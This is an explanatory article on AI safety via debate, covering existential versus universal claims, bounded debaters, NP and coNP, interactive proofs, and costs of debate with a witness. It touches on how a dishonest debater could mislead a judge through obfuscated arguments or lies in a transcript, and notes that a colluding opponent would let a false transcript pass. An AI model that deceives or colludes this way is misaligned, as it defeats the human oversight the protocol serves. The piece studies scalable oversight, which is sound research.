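# Claims that something exists and claims that nothing exists, in debate between bounded debaters

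## Debates, witnesses and debaters with limited computing power

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge. The judge, usually a person, knows far less than either debater and checks only a small part of the dispute before naming a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* to get past a limit of ordinary training from human feedback. People can reward good answers only if they can tell them from bad ones, and a long program or a hundred-page analysis may be too much for anyone to judge directly.

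A debater who claims that something exists, such as a bug, can win by showing it. But a debater with limited computing power may fail to defend a true claim that no such thing exists, because there is no single thing to show.

### The debate game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
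4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The model is trained by self-play. It argues both sides over many debates, and training strengthens whatever wins, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Once trained, the system can stop after step 2 and simply answer.

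Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate can be short because each debater attacks wherever the other looks weakest, so the judge follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments and never sees a full comparison of the two places.

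All of this depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in the debate game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". According to the paper, whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. There are specific reasons to doubt that it holds for claims that nothing of a given kind exists.

### A code change and two opposite claims

Suppose an AI system has changed a program, and someone wants to know whether the new code can crash. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate of this kind, in which one debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, saying that the library behaves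 differently. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs another version. The judge now only has to check which version is installed.

In a simpler example that is enough for most purposes, the change affects one function, which reads eight bytes of input. One debater claims that some input crashes the function, and the other claims that no input does.

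The claim that some input crashes a function is existential, because it says that at least one object has a stated property. The claim that no input crashes the function is universal, because it says that every input is safe. If C(x) means "input x crashes the function", the first debater asserts ∃x C(x) and the second asserts ∀x ¬C(x). Each claim is the negation of the other, so when two debaters contradict each other about whether something exists, one of them has to defend a universal claim, however the question is worded. For example, "the change is safe" is a claim about every input, even though it does not mention inputs.

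A witness is an object that proves an existential claim once someone has checked it. Here it is an eight-byte input that makes the function crash, and the judge can check this by running the function. The claim needs a time limit, such as a crash within a million steps, so that the check is guaranteed to end. The universal claim, that no input crashes the function, has no witness of this sort, because handling one input correctly is evidence only about that input. There are 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take roughly 585,000 years.

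### Bounded debaters and the judge as an oracle

Irving and colleagues assumed, as a simplification, that debaters have unlimited computing power, to find out what the judge's weakness alone would rule out. In theory, it rules out rather little. An unbounded debater could try all 2^64 inputs, or all 2^1000 for a longer input, and learn whether any of them causes a crash.

Real AI systems are bounded debaters, meaning they can do only a limited amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) call the original assumption of unlimited computing power too strong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already dropped that assumption for the honest debater. In its model, the honest debater can take only a modest number of steps, while the dishonest one may have unlimited power. This is the cautious choice, because rules that protect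 a weak honest debater from an all-powerful liar also protect it from a liar with limited power.

An honest debater with limited computing power may not know the right answer. Even if it does, it may lose because its opponent has built an obfuscated argument, one with an error that neither debater can locate.

The theory also needs a model of the judge. A machine can detect a crash, but whether a returned value is wrong or a contract clause is ambiguous depends on what people would say about it. Nobody has the code for human judgement, so theorists treat it as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time without showing how it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the oracle to represent other outside feedback, such as search results and camera observations.

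The number of questions the judge puts to the oracle measures how much human time a debate takes, since a person must answer each one. The debaters also consult the oracle, but they do so by predicting, from what they have learned, how a person would answer. The scheme can therefore scale to very long computations, which the debaters work through while a person checks a handful of the steps.

In some well-known results in complexity theory, a weak checker verifies the work of a single, much stronger prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that the main ones become false when the computation may consult a black box. Making two provers compete recovers much of what is lost. According to Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, all earlier theoretical work on debate modelled human judgement as a black box.

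The model optimistically assumes that debaters predict human judgement very accurately and that the judgement itself is sound. The 2023 paper lists relaxing both assumptions among its open problems.

### Polynomial time, NP and coNP

Theorists usually assume that a bounded debater can run only polynomial-time algorithms. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of size n grows no faster than n^k for some fixed k. For example, finding two guests on a list who share a birthday by comparing every pair takes about n²/2 comparisons, which is 499,500 for a thousand guests. Trying every n-bit input takes 2^n steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers.

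NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A list of 300 names is a witness, and checking it takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Finding the names is much harder, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying all the groups. In the formal version, the size of the group is part of the question. Another example is whether a number m has a factor greater than 1 and smaller than some n. The factor is the witness, and one division checks it.

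The definition extends to questions that involve human judgement. In the 2023 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the algorithm that checks the witness may also query the oracle, up to a polynomial number of times. A witness can then be a plan in ordinary language, as long as a patient person could check the argument for it line by line.

coNP is the mirror image: the yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have short, checkable witnesses. "Is it true that no 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other?" is in coNP, because one such group proves that the answer is "no". In mathematics, one may ask whether a logical formula comes out true whatever truth values its variables take. A single assignment that makes it false settles the matter. If the answer is "yes", 100 variables leave 2^100 assignments to rule out, by trying them or by some cleverer argument.

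So "does some input crash the new code?" is in NP, and "is the new code free of crashing inputs?" is in coNP, although both ask about the same fact. For some questions in coNP, both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues focus the main results of their 2026 paper on these questions. Nobody knows whether this is true of every question in coNP, which would make NP and coNP the same class. If they were the same, every true claim that no input crashes the code would have a certificate of absence, a short object that proves the claim when checked. A bounded debater might still be unable to find the certificate.

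### Where the two open questions stand

If P = NP, then NP = coNP (Rao 2018, *Lecture 11*). Every question in NP would then have a fast algorithm, and swapping "yes" and "no" in its output would answer the opposite question just as fast, so every question in coNP would be in P too. A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. The converse does not follow, since P could differ from NP while NP equals coNP.

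Whether P equals NP and whether NP equals coNP were both open questions in early December 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on December 3 that P versus NP remained unsettled. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also settle P versus NP, so no such proof was known. No proof that they are equal had appeared either, and Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a web page on open problems dated December 5, still lists as open the questions about proof length that bear on NP versus coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

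On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP differ. These two classes are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, concerned with circuits that add and multiply numbers. The result does not settle whether P and NP differ, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and expects no proof within his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is less sure that a proof will take that long. His confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% when the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve a standard logic puzzle), then rose to 96% after the VP result.

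When designing a debate, it is sensible to assume that bounded debaters cannot always find witnesses that exist, and that some true claims that nothing exists have no short certificate, although neither assumption has been proven.

### What a debate promises each side

A protocol, the set of rules for a debate, has two guarantees. Suppose debater A answers "yes" to the question "does some input crash the new code?" and debater B answers "no". Completeness means that if "yes" is true, an honest A wins with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness means that if "no" is true, an honest B limits A's chance of winning to at most s, whatever A does. The 2023 definition requires c to be above one half and s below it, and requires the honest debater to stay within its computing budget in both cases.

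One protocol in that paper achieves c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. This gap is enough to get a reliable verdict by repeating the debate and taking the majority. With 101 independent runs, an honest debater who wins each with probability 3/5 wins the majority about 98% of the time.

Which debater each guarantee protects depends only on how the question is worded. If the question is instead whether the code is free of crashing inputs, completeness protects the debater who says that it is safe, and soundness protects the one who says that it crashes. A protocol that offers only one of the two guarantees is of little use for training. If honest debaters could win when a crash exists but lost when none does, the zero-sum reward would train the model to stop saying "no input crashes it", even when that was true. Li and colleagues point out that with both guarantees, honesty can be a dominant strategy for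 both debaters, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the opponent does.

The practical question is therefore whether the honest one of two bounded debaters can win whichever answer is true. For the code change, the honest debater wins easily if it has found a crashing input, because showing those eight bytes settles the debate. But a crashing input may exist that neither debater can find. Or none may exist, and the honest debater may only be able to say that it searched and found nothing.

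## Working out what each side would have to show

Before setting up a debate, it helps to work out what an honest debater on each side would have to put in front of the judge. This takes three steps:

1. Write the question with its quantifiers, "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀).
2. Write the negation, which the other debater will argue. Every ∃ becomes ∀, every ∀ becomes ∃, and the property at the end gains a "not".
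3. Suppose that each claim in turn is true, and ask whether an honest debater could produce an object that proves it within its computing budget.

For the eight-byte function, the first two steps give ∃x C(x) and ∀x ¬C(x), and nearly all the effort goes into the third. Suppose a debater can run the function on a billion random inputs. If one input in a million causes a crash, the debater will see about a thousand crashes. If only one of the 2^64 inputs does, the debater's chance of hitting it is about one in 18 billion, even though the formula is the same in both cases.

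### Four positions for an honest debater

When an honest debater has spent its budget, it is in one of four positions:

| What the debater has | What it can show the judge | Example from the code change |
|---|---|---|
| A witness | The witness | An input that crashes the function |
| Knowledge that a witness exists, but no witness | Its reasons for thinking so | A log of last night's crash that does not include the input |
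| A certificate of absence | The certificate | A proof, checkable line by line, that the function never reads outside its memory |
| Only a search that found nothing | A record of the search | A billion random inputs without a crash |

(The proof in the third row certifies that the function is free of crashes only if reading outside its memory is the one way it can crash.)

People often know that a witness exists without having one. A hash function that turns inputs of any length into 256 bits must give some two inputs the same output, because there are more inputs than outputs, yet its designers aim to make such a pair impossible to find in practice. A quick test can also show that a number is composite without revealing a factor. In both examples a debater can still win by giving a short proof that the judge can check. If a debater believes the program can crash only from having seen many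 similar programs fail, it has no such proof.

A debater whose search found nothing may not know which side is right. If two debaters have run the same billion tests, they have the same evidence, whichever answer each gives.

### Short routes and long routes

A small change of wording can move a question from one position to another. For example, in a connected network of 30 machines and 60 links, we can ask whether any route from machine A to machine B that visits no machine twice (a simple path) has at most k links, or whether any has more than k.

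When the question is whether a route of at most k links joins A to B, both sides have something to show. A debater labels A with 0, the machines next to A with 1, their unlabelled neighbours with 2, and so on. This takes about two look-ups per link. If B's label is k or less, following the labels back from B gives the route. If B's label is greater than k, the labels are a certificate of absence, because the labels at the two ends of a link never differ by more than one, so a route of at most k links can't get from label 0 to B's label. An opponent who rejects the certificate has to name a link that breaks this rule, and the judge checks that link.

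Ruling out a route with "more than k" links is harder. A route with more than 28 links would have to pass through all 30 machines. Deciding whether a network has a route through every machine is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. There are about 3 × 10^29 orders in which to visit the 28 machines between A and B. Good algorithms skip most of them, but no known algorithm runs in polynomial time. A debater who has found a long route can show it, but one who says there is none can usually only report that a search didn't find one.

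A claim that no route exists is sometimes easy to prove. If some machine other than A and B has only one link, no route can pass through it, so pointing out that machine proves that no route visits all 30. The question also stays easy when k is small and fixed, as in "more than three links", however large the network is. The third step therefore has to address the specific question, with its actual numbers.

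### Claims with several quantifiers

Many practical claims nest one quantifier inside another. For example, an engineer might claim that some order for updating 100 servers keeps a service running even if any three of them fail during the update. If H(x, y) means "order x keeps the service running despite failure y", the claim is ∃x ∀y H(x, y) and its negation is ∀x ∃y ¬H(x, y). In a debate, each quantifier corresponds to one turn. Alice names an order, Bob names three servers, and the judge simulates that one case. Bob only has to find a failure that breaks the order Alice named.

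Each side's budget limits what it can show. Alice can test her order against every failure of three servers, since there are only 161,700 of them. If the claim is about any twenty servers, there are about 5 × 10^20 cases, too many to check, so she can only offer a partial search that found no fatal failure. Bob needs a way to find a fatal failure for any order Alice might name.

Irving and colleagues extend this pattern. One "there is" gives NP, and "there is, for every" gives the next class up, Σ₂P. Each further turn adds one quantifier and one level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

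One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting the primes among numbers of up to n bits. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and so on, until a single number is left for the judge to test. With 200-bit numbers this takes about 200 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check one number. But the fastest counting algorithm the paper cites needs about 2^100 steps at this size. Without a computation of that order, an honest Alice cannot give the right counts and an honest Bob cannot tell which half is wrong.

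The theorem assumes unlimited computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a winning strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it. They also doubt that any AI system will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, and think a system that seems to solve such problems has probably learned something about the cases that actually come up. If so, whether a debater can answer a question within its budget depends on where the question comes from as well as on its form. For example, long routes may be easy to find in real computer networks but out of reach in a network that an adversary designed.

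Logicians use the same turn-taking in semantic games. A verifier defends a claim and chooses the object for each "there is". A falsifier attacks the claim and chooses the object for each "for every". If the claim contains only "for every" and "and", the falsifier makes all the moves. If it contains only "there is" and "or", the verifier does. According to Northeastern University's *Debates and Proofs*, a page of course notes, a win for the side that makes all the moves is a proof. A falsifier who wins this way has shown a counterexample, and a verifier has shown a witness. A win for the side that never moves proves nothing, because the opponent may have played badly. For example, the defender of "No input crashes the code" has no moves to make, so if it wins, the judge learns only that this opponent did not find a crash.

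### Deciding and proving

A debater may always know the right answer and still be unable to prove it. Bellare and Goldwasser (1994), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, study how large the gap between knowing and proving can be. They use interactive proofs, a relative of debate in which a single prover answers questions from a randomized polynomial-time verifier over many rounds. The prover must convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3 (completeness), and no prover, however powerful, may convince it of a false claim with probability greater than 1/3 (soundness).

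An honest prover is called "competitive" if it needs only the power to decide questions of the type in dispute. It works in polynomial time, but it can get a correct "yes" or "no" to any such question without computing the answer itself.

For "yes" answers to NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are also in NP), a competitive prover always exists. The long-route problem shows why. Suppose a prover can always tell whether a network contains a route from A to B with more than k links. It removes the links one at a time, checking after each removal whether such a route remains. If one does, the prover leaves the link out. Otherwise it puts the link back. After 60 checks, one for each link, only the links of a single long route are left, and the prover can show that route to the verifier.

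Nobody knew a comparable method for "no" answers. Bellare and Goldwasser report that every interactive proof then known for a coNP-complete problem (one of the hardest in coNP) needed a prover that could do more than decide the problem. The weakest prover known to suffice ran in polynomial time with a #P oracle, a black box that counts witnesses. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder, but for them a prover that could decide the problem was enough, because it could also count witnesses.

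Counting comes in because "there is no witness" means "the number of witnesses is zero". Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, turns a logical formula into an arithmetic expression that comes to zero exactly when no assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. The expression is a sum over all assignments, and the usual protocol, called sum-check, deals with one variable per round:

1. The prover claims that the sum is zero.
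2. It leaves the first variable open, adds up over all the others, and sends the resulting polynomial in that one variable.
3. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum. It then replaces the variable with a random number, and the prover has to defend the value there.
4. They repeat this for each variable. At the end every variable has a number, and the verifier evaluates the expression itself.

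If the sum is not zero, the prover has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so the false one almost certainly has the wrong value at a random point. The prover then has another false claim to defend in the next round, and the verifier catches the last one with the final evaluation. The verifier does little work, but with 100 variables the prover has to add up 2^99 terms to compute its first message. An oracle that only decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment does not supply these sums.

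The number of rounds here grows in proportion to the number of variables, and it probably cannot shrink very far. Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy*, show that if all of coNP had proofs with far fewer rounds, complexity classes that most researchers believe to be distinct would be equal.

### Other ways to cut the prover's work

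More recent work compares the prover with an existing algorithm rather than a decider. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024), in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, note that a polynomial-time prover for a coNP-complete problem would imply that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve everything in NP, which few researchers believe. They therefore require only that the prover's running time stay within a polynomial factor of the algorithm's. The classic protocols fail this requirement because their provers work through the formula's complete truth table, even for formulas that an ordinary solver would handle quickly. Czerner and colleagues give a protocol whose prover meets it relative to the Davis-Putnam procedure, an algorithm from the 1960s that is much better than brute force but much slower than modern solvers.

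*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using two provers who cannot communicate. The protocol starts from a resolution refutation, a step-by-step derivation of a contradiction from the formula. The refutation can be exponentially longer than the formula, but the verifier's time grows only with the length of the formula and the logarithm of the refutation's length. The provers' time is at most proportional to the refutation's length times the number of variables. On test formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional checker, while the provers took about 150 times as long as the solver used for comparison.

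So a debater with a certificate of absence may not need one short enough for the judge to read, but it still has to find a refutation. The verifier also has to trust that the provers are not in contact, which it cannot check. Czerner and colleagues therefore recommend protocols that depend on this condition for catching mistakes, not for security against an attacker. Debaters do not normally meet the condition either, since they see each other's statements.

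*Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (Hirahara, 2015) comes closer to debate. It shows that a weak judge with two rival deciders, at least one of which is always right, can settle NP-complete questions and their negations. In the case of the long routes, suppose one decider says that a route with more than k links exists, and the other says that none does. The judge can put the link-removal questions to the first decider. If such a route is left at the end, it exists. If not, the first decider must have given a wrong answer somewhere, so the second is always right, and the judge can accept that there is no long route even though the second decider has offered no proof.

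When Hirahara wrote, nobody knew whether a judge could check NP-complete answers in this way with only one decider, so having a rival seems to make a difference. But one of the two deciders has to be right about every question of the type, which a bounded debater probably cannot manage for an NP-complete problem. If it fails to produce a long route, that may only mean the search was too hard for it.

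### A case where absence is easier to prove

In the examples so far, the debater who says that something exists has had an easier job, or at least no harder one. Bellare and Goldwasser discuss a problem in which that debater has the harder job. A number x has a square root modulo N if there is a whole number y such that y² and x leave the same remainder when divided by N, where x and y have no factor in common with N. "x has a square root modulo N" is an existential claim, with y as the witness, and "x has no square root modulo N" is universal.

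For the universal claim there is a protocol in which the prover only has to be able to tell which numbers have roots:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin and picks a random number r.
2. If the coin shows heads, it sends the remainder of r² modulo N. If it shows tails, it sends the remainder of x·r².
3. The prover says which side the coin showed.
4. They repeat this k times, and the verifier accepts if every answer was right.

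If x has no root, r² always has one and x·r² never does, so a prover who can decide which numbers have roots is right every time. If x does have a root, x·r² is a random square just as r² is, so the message gives no information about the coin and even a prover with unlimited power can only guess. That prover passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, less than one in a million.

When N = 15, the numbers below N that share no factor with it are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14. Their squares leave only the remainders 1 and 4 when divided by 15, so 2 has no square root modulo 15. Heads then produces 1 or 4 and tails produces 2 or 8, so the prover can always tell them apart. If the prover falsely claims that 4 has no square root, heads and tails both produce 1 or 4 with equal probability, and the prover can't tell which came up.

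The protocol works only if the verifier keeps its coin secret. The prover proves that no root exists by doing something it could not do reliably if one existed, and it never shows the verifier an object.

The obvious way to prove the existential claim is to show the root y. But finding a root for a large N is hard without N's factors, and being able to decide whether a root exists is not known to help. Bellare and Goldwasser write that all known interactive proofs that a root exists require the ability to factor N. In their view, the most interesting open question in the paper is whether a competitive prover could prove that a root exists.

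Proofs that numbers have no square root modulo N can be used to prove that a number x has one in a special case, where everyone already knows that N is a product of a fixed number of different odd primes. With two primes, the numbers that share no factor with N fall into four equal classes, one of which contains the numbers with roots. The product of two of these numbers has a root exactly when they are in the same class. For N = 15 the classes are {1, 4}, {2, 8}, {7, 13} and {11, 14}. To prove that x has a root, the prover picks one number from each of the three classes without roots. It then gives nine proofs that a number has no root, one for each pick, each product of two picks, and each product of x with a pick. The first six show that the picks come from three different classes without roots, and the last three show that x is in none of those classes, so x must have a root.

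Here the prover establishes that something exists by proving only that other things do not. The method becomes impractical as the number of primes grows, because s primes give 2^s classes. Ten primes would require 524,799 proofs.

Bellare and Goldwasser also prove that this gap extends beyond square roots. Under an assumption about the difficulty of certain problems with enormous running times, some questions in NP have no competitive interactive proof. For those questions, a debater that could always tell whether a witness exists would still be unable to prove that one does.

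The quantifier therefore gives a good first guess at which side will have the easier job, but the answer depends on whether an honest debater can find a witness, build a certificate or pass a test that it would fail if its claim were false.

### The limit for polynomial-time debaters

Barnes and Christiano conclude in *Debate update*, a report on their experiments with human debaters, that if the honest debater is bounded, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing resources to verify. If the debaters are in the complexity class P, for example, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA.

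MA stands for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, sends Arthur one message. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, and he may flip coins and accept a small chance of error. MA is NP with a checker that can use random samples. A judge samples in this way by asking several people the same question when their answers vary.

The limit arises because Arthur can run the debate himself when the honest debaters on both sides run in polynomial time. Merlin sends him a program that plays Alice's side, and Arthur runs it against the honest Bob and acts as judge. If Alice's claim is true, some program will probably win. If it is false, the honest Bob will probably beat any program Merlin sends. So any problem the debate can settle is already in MA, though the debate does save human time. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives a related result for debates that use an oracle.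 It shows that one prover is enough if the honest opponent is efficient.

Because of this limit, there is probably no set of rules under which polynomial-time debaters can settle every claim that nothing exists. If every question in coNP were in MA, a single message would be enough to prove any true claim of absence, and by an older result that Selman and Sengupta cite, the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse. Most researchers do not expect this collapse. Even for a question in MA, the debaters have to find the short proof.

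Barnes and Christiano think the limit has caused serious problems in their experiments with people. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may rely on concepts built up through long experience, and the argument becomes much longer without them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of doubly-efficient debate, describes the same problem for AI systems. A system might have learned a shortcut that answers a question in 10,000 steps, while the version that people can check takes the cube of that, or a trillion. Both numbers are polynomial, so the theory treats them alike, but a debater that has only enough compute for the shortcut knows the answer and can't show that it is correct.

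## Debating a claim that something exists

Debate is easiest to run when a debater has a witness and can write out every step of checking it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the rules for this case in 2023 and called it "debate with a witness". It is a form of doubly-efficient debate, so called because the honest debater and the judge both have limited time.

Before the debate, the parties agree on a procedure for checking a proposed witness. The procedure can be a program, a list of instructions in ordinary language or a mixture of the two, and some steps may depend on what a person would say. Alice claims that a witness exists, and Bob denies it.

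1. Alice names a witness.
2. She writes the transcript of the check, one line per step, ending in "accept". Where a step calls for human judgement, she writes the answer she predicts a person would give.
3. Bob names one line that he says is wrong, along with the earlier lines it depends on.
4. The judge reads only those lines and decides whether the disputed line follows from the others, asking a person if the line is a matter of judgement. If the line is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

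If Alice's witness is good, she writes the true transcript and Bob has no wrong line to name, however powerful he is. If no witness exists, the check rejects whatever she named, so a transcript that ends in "accept" must contain a line that does not follow from the lines before it. Bob can find such a line by running the check himself. He should name the first line where his transcript differs from hers, because later lines may follow correctly from the bad one, and the judge would approve those.

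The judge also has to confirm that the last line is "accept". Otherwise Alice could win with a flawless transcript of a failed check.

### Cross-examination

Reading a million lines at one line a second would take a person eleven and a half days without a break. The judge can skip nearly all of them because the rules allow cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* as part of their 2019 work at OpenAI. The judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater, which cannot communicate with each other. A copy of Alice that has not seen Bob's objection cannot adjust its answer to fit it. Copies of a language model are easy to make, since anyone can delete the earlier messages from the model's context and ask it again. The judge can also look up single lines of the transcript without reading the rest.

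Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol without cross-examination, in which the judge has to process much more. Alice states the complete contents of the computer's memory halfway through the check, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until one step is left. A check with a million steps takes about 20 rounds, and the judge has to go through a full copy of the memory in each one. If the check uses a megabyte of memory, the judge processes about 20 megabytes to settle one step.

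### What the debate costs

Theorem 7.1 of the 2023 paper gives the resources needed for debate with a witness when people always give the same answer to the same question. It covers every question in NP, including those whose checks consult people. T is the number of steps in the check, and l is the length of a question to a person. O(T) means "at most some fixed multiple of T".

- Each debater's time is O(T) in the theorem. The proof takes its costs from an earlier theorem that gives O(T log T), which is the safer figure. Either way, an honest debater does little more work than it takes to run the check once. Predicting a person's answer counts as one step.
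- The judge's time is O(l log T). The judge has to read one question, and finding each piece of it in the transcript takes an address of about log T bits.
- The number of questions the judge puts to people is O(1), meaning that it does not grow with T. In this protocol it is at most one.

The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so completeness is 1 and soundness is 0.

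### A transcript of a million lines

If Alice claims that some eight-byte input crashes the new function, she can name the input and the judge can run the function on it, with no need for debate. Debate becomes useful when the check involves judgement. Suppose she claims that some eight-byte input makes the function return a value that the written specification forbids. Checking one input takes 1,000,000 steps, of which 998,000 are machine operations. The other 2,000 are questions about the specification, such as whether an order with a quantity of zero counts as an "empty order". At a minute per question, a person would need about 33 hours to answer them.

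Alice names eight bytes, runs the check on them and writes out the million lines, including her 2,000 predictions. Bob runs the same check on the same bytes and compares his lines with hers. Suppose Alice's claim is false and their versions first differ at line 412,207. Bob sends the judge that line's number and the numbers of the lines it depends on.

If Alice has added 250 and 9 on that line and written 269, the judge spots the error without asking anyone. If the line is the question about empty orders, the judge asks a person, who spends a minute on it, and nobody has to answer the other 1,999 questions.

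Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate that when each step is a simple logical operation on two earlier values, the judge has to read the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, plus three, in bits. For a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 give the address of the disputed line and three give its value and its two inputs. Doubling the length of the transcript adds one bit. The paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but the count also holds for bounded debaters here, because both only have to run a check of known length. A question of judgement takes longer to read, since the judge needs its full wording.

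After training, the two systems still debate, but without a human judge. The user relies on Alice's answer unless Bob objects to a step.

### Why the opponent never has to prove that nothing exists

Bob claims that no eight-byte input makes the function return a forbidden value. Running the check on all 2^64 inputs would take about 1.8 × 10^25 steps, but Bob never has to do this. Once Alice names an input, the only question left is whether the check accepts it.

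To win, Bob has to show that some line of Alice's transcript is wrong. This is also an existential claim, so both debaters have a witness to present. Alice presents eight bytes, and Bob presents the number of the wrong line, which he can find in about a million steps.

A win for Bob proves only that Alice's input fails the check. It is evidence about the other 2^64 − 1 inputs only if Alice would have named one that passes, if any existed.

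Bob is needed because Alice could lie in just one of her 2,000 predictions. A judge who checked one at random would catch the lie only once in 2,000 debates, but Bob can say where to look. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that a judge with a single prover has to check every answer when the outcome depends on all of them being right. They also show that one prover is enough if changing a small fraction ε of the answers would not change the outcome. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the number of questions the judge asks is proportional to 1/ε, which is on the order of a hundred questions for ε = 1%.

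Chen and colleagues look for alternatives because they doubt that debate's conditions are realistic. The two systems must have equal abilities and the right incentives to debate, and one of them must be truthful. In the code example, Bob must be able to rerun Alice's check and willing to report what he finds. If he is too weak to rerun it, or is cooperating with her, a false transcript will pass.

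### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Theorem 7.2 treats each answer as the response of a randomly chosen person. It covers questions in MA, where some witness passes the check with probability above 2/3 if the claim is true, and every witness passes with probability below 1/3 if it is false. (MA is also about as far as debate between polynomial-time debaters can go, as the previous section explained.)

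For each question in the check, Alice now writes the probability that a random person would say "yes". The debaters then use that probability to pick at random which answer goes into the transcript. To do this, each asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is random and independent of the other, so neither debater can control it. Bob can stop the debate at any line. The judge then puts that line's question to many people, and Alice loses if her probability is too far from the share who said "yes". If Bob never stops the debate, the last line decides it.

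Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study, predicting that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, and the judge asks a group of raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. In the version with a witness, the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps, and Alice must also devise the plan for the review. The plan and its justification are the witness.

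Small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up over a long check, so the theorem requires the check to be "K-Lipschitz": if the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability that the check accepts changes by less than Kδ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare averaging people's answers, which small errors barely affect, with testing whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If each of 1,000 answers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the result of the second test is wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues doubt that this test is meaningful when the answers come from people.

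The judge asks O(K²) questions and runs in time O(K² + l log T), while each debater runs in time O(K²T log T). Any check of T steps meets the Lipschitz condition for some K of order T, so the condition helps only if K is small. To save human effort, K must be well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 when T is a million.

Completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5. The soundness figure is the sum of the possible errors. A false claim passes the check with probability at most 1/3, inaccuracy in the protocol's probabilities adds at most 1/150, and allowances for unlucky samples add 1/25 and 1/50.

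The constants hidden in O(K²) are very large. Even with K = 1, the judge in the paper's protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because it has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. Running the check in the code example once with real people would take only 2,000 answers. The computer-checked proof uses different constants, but the theorem is still best read as a result about very long checks. A practical debate would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

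### What the theorems leave out

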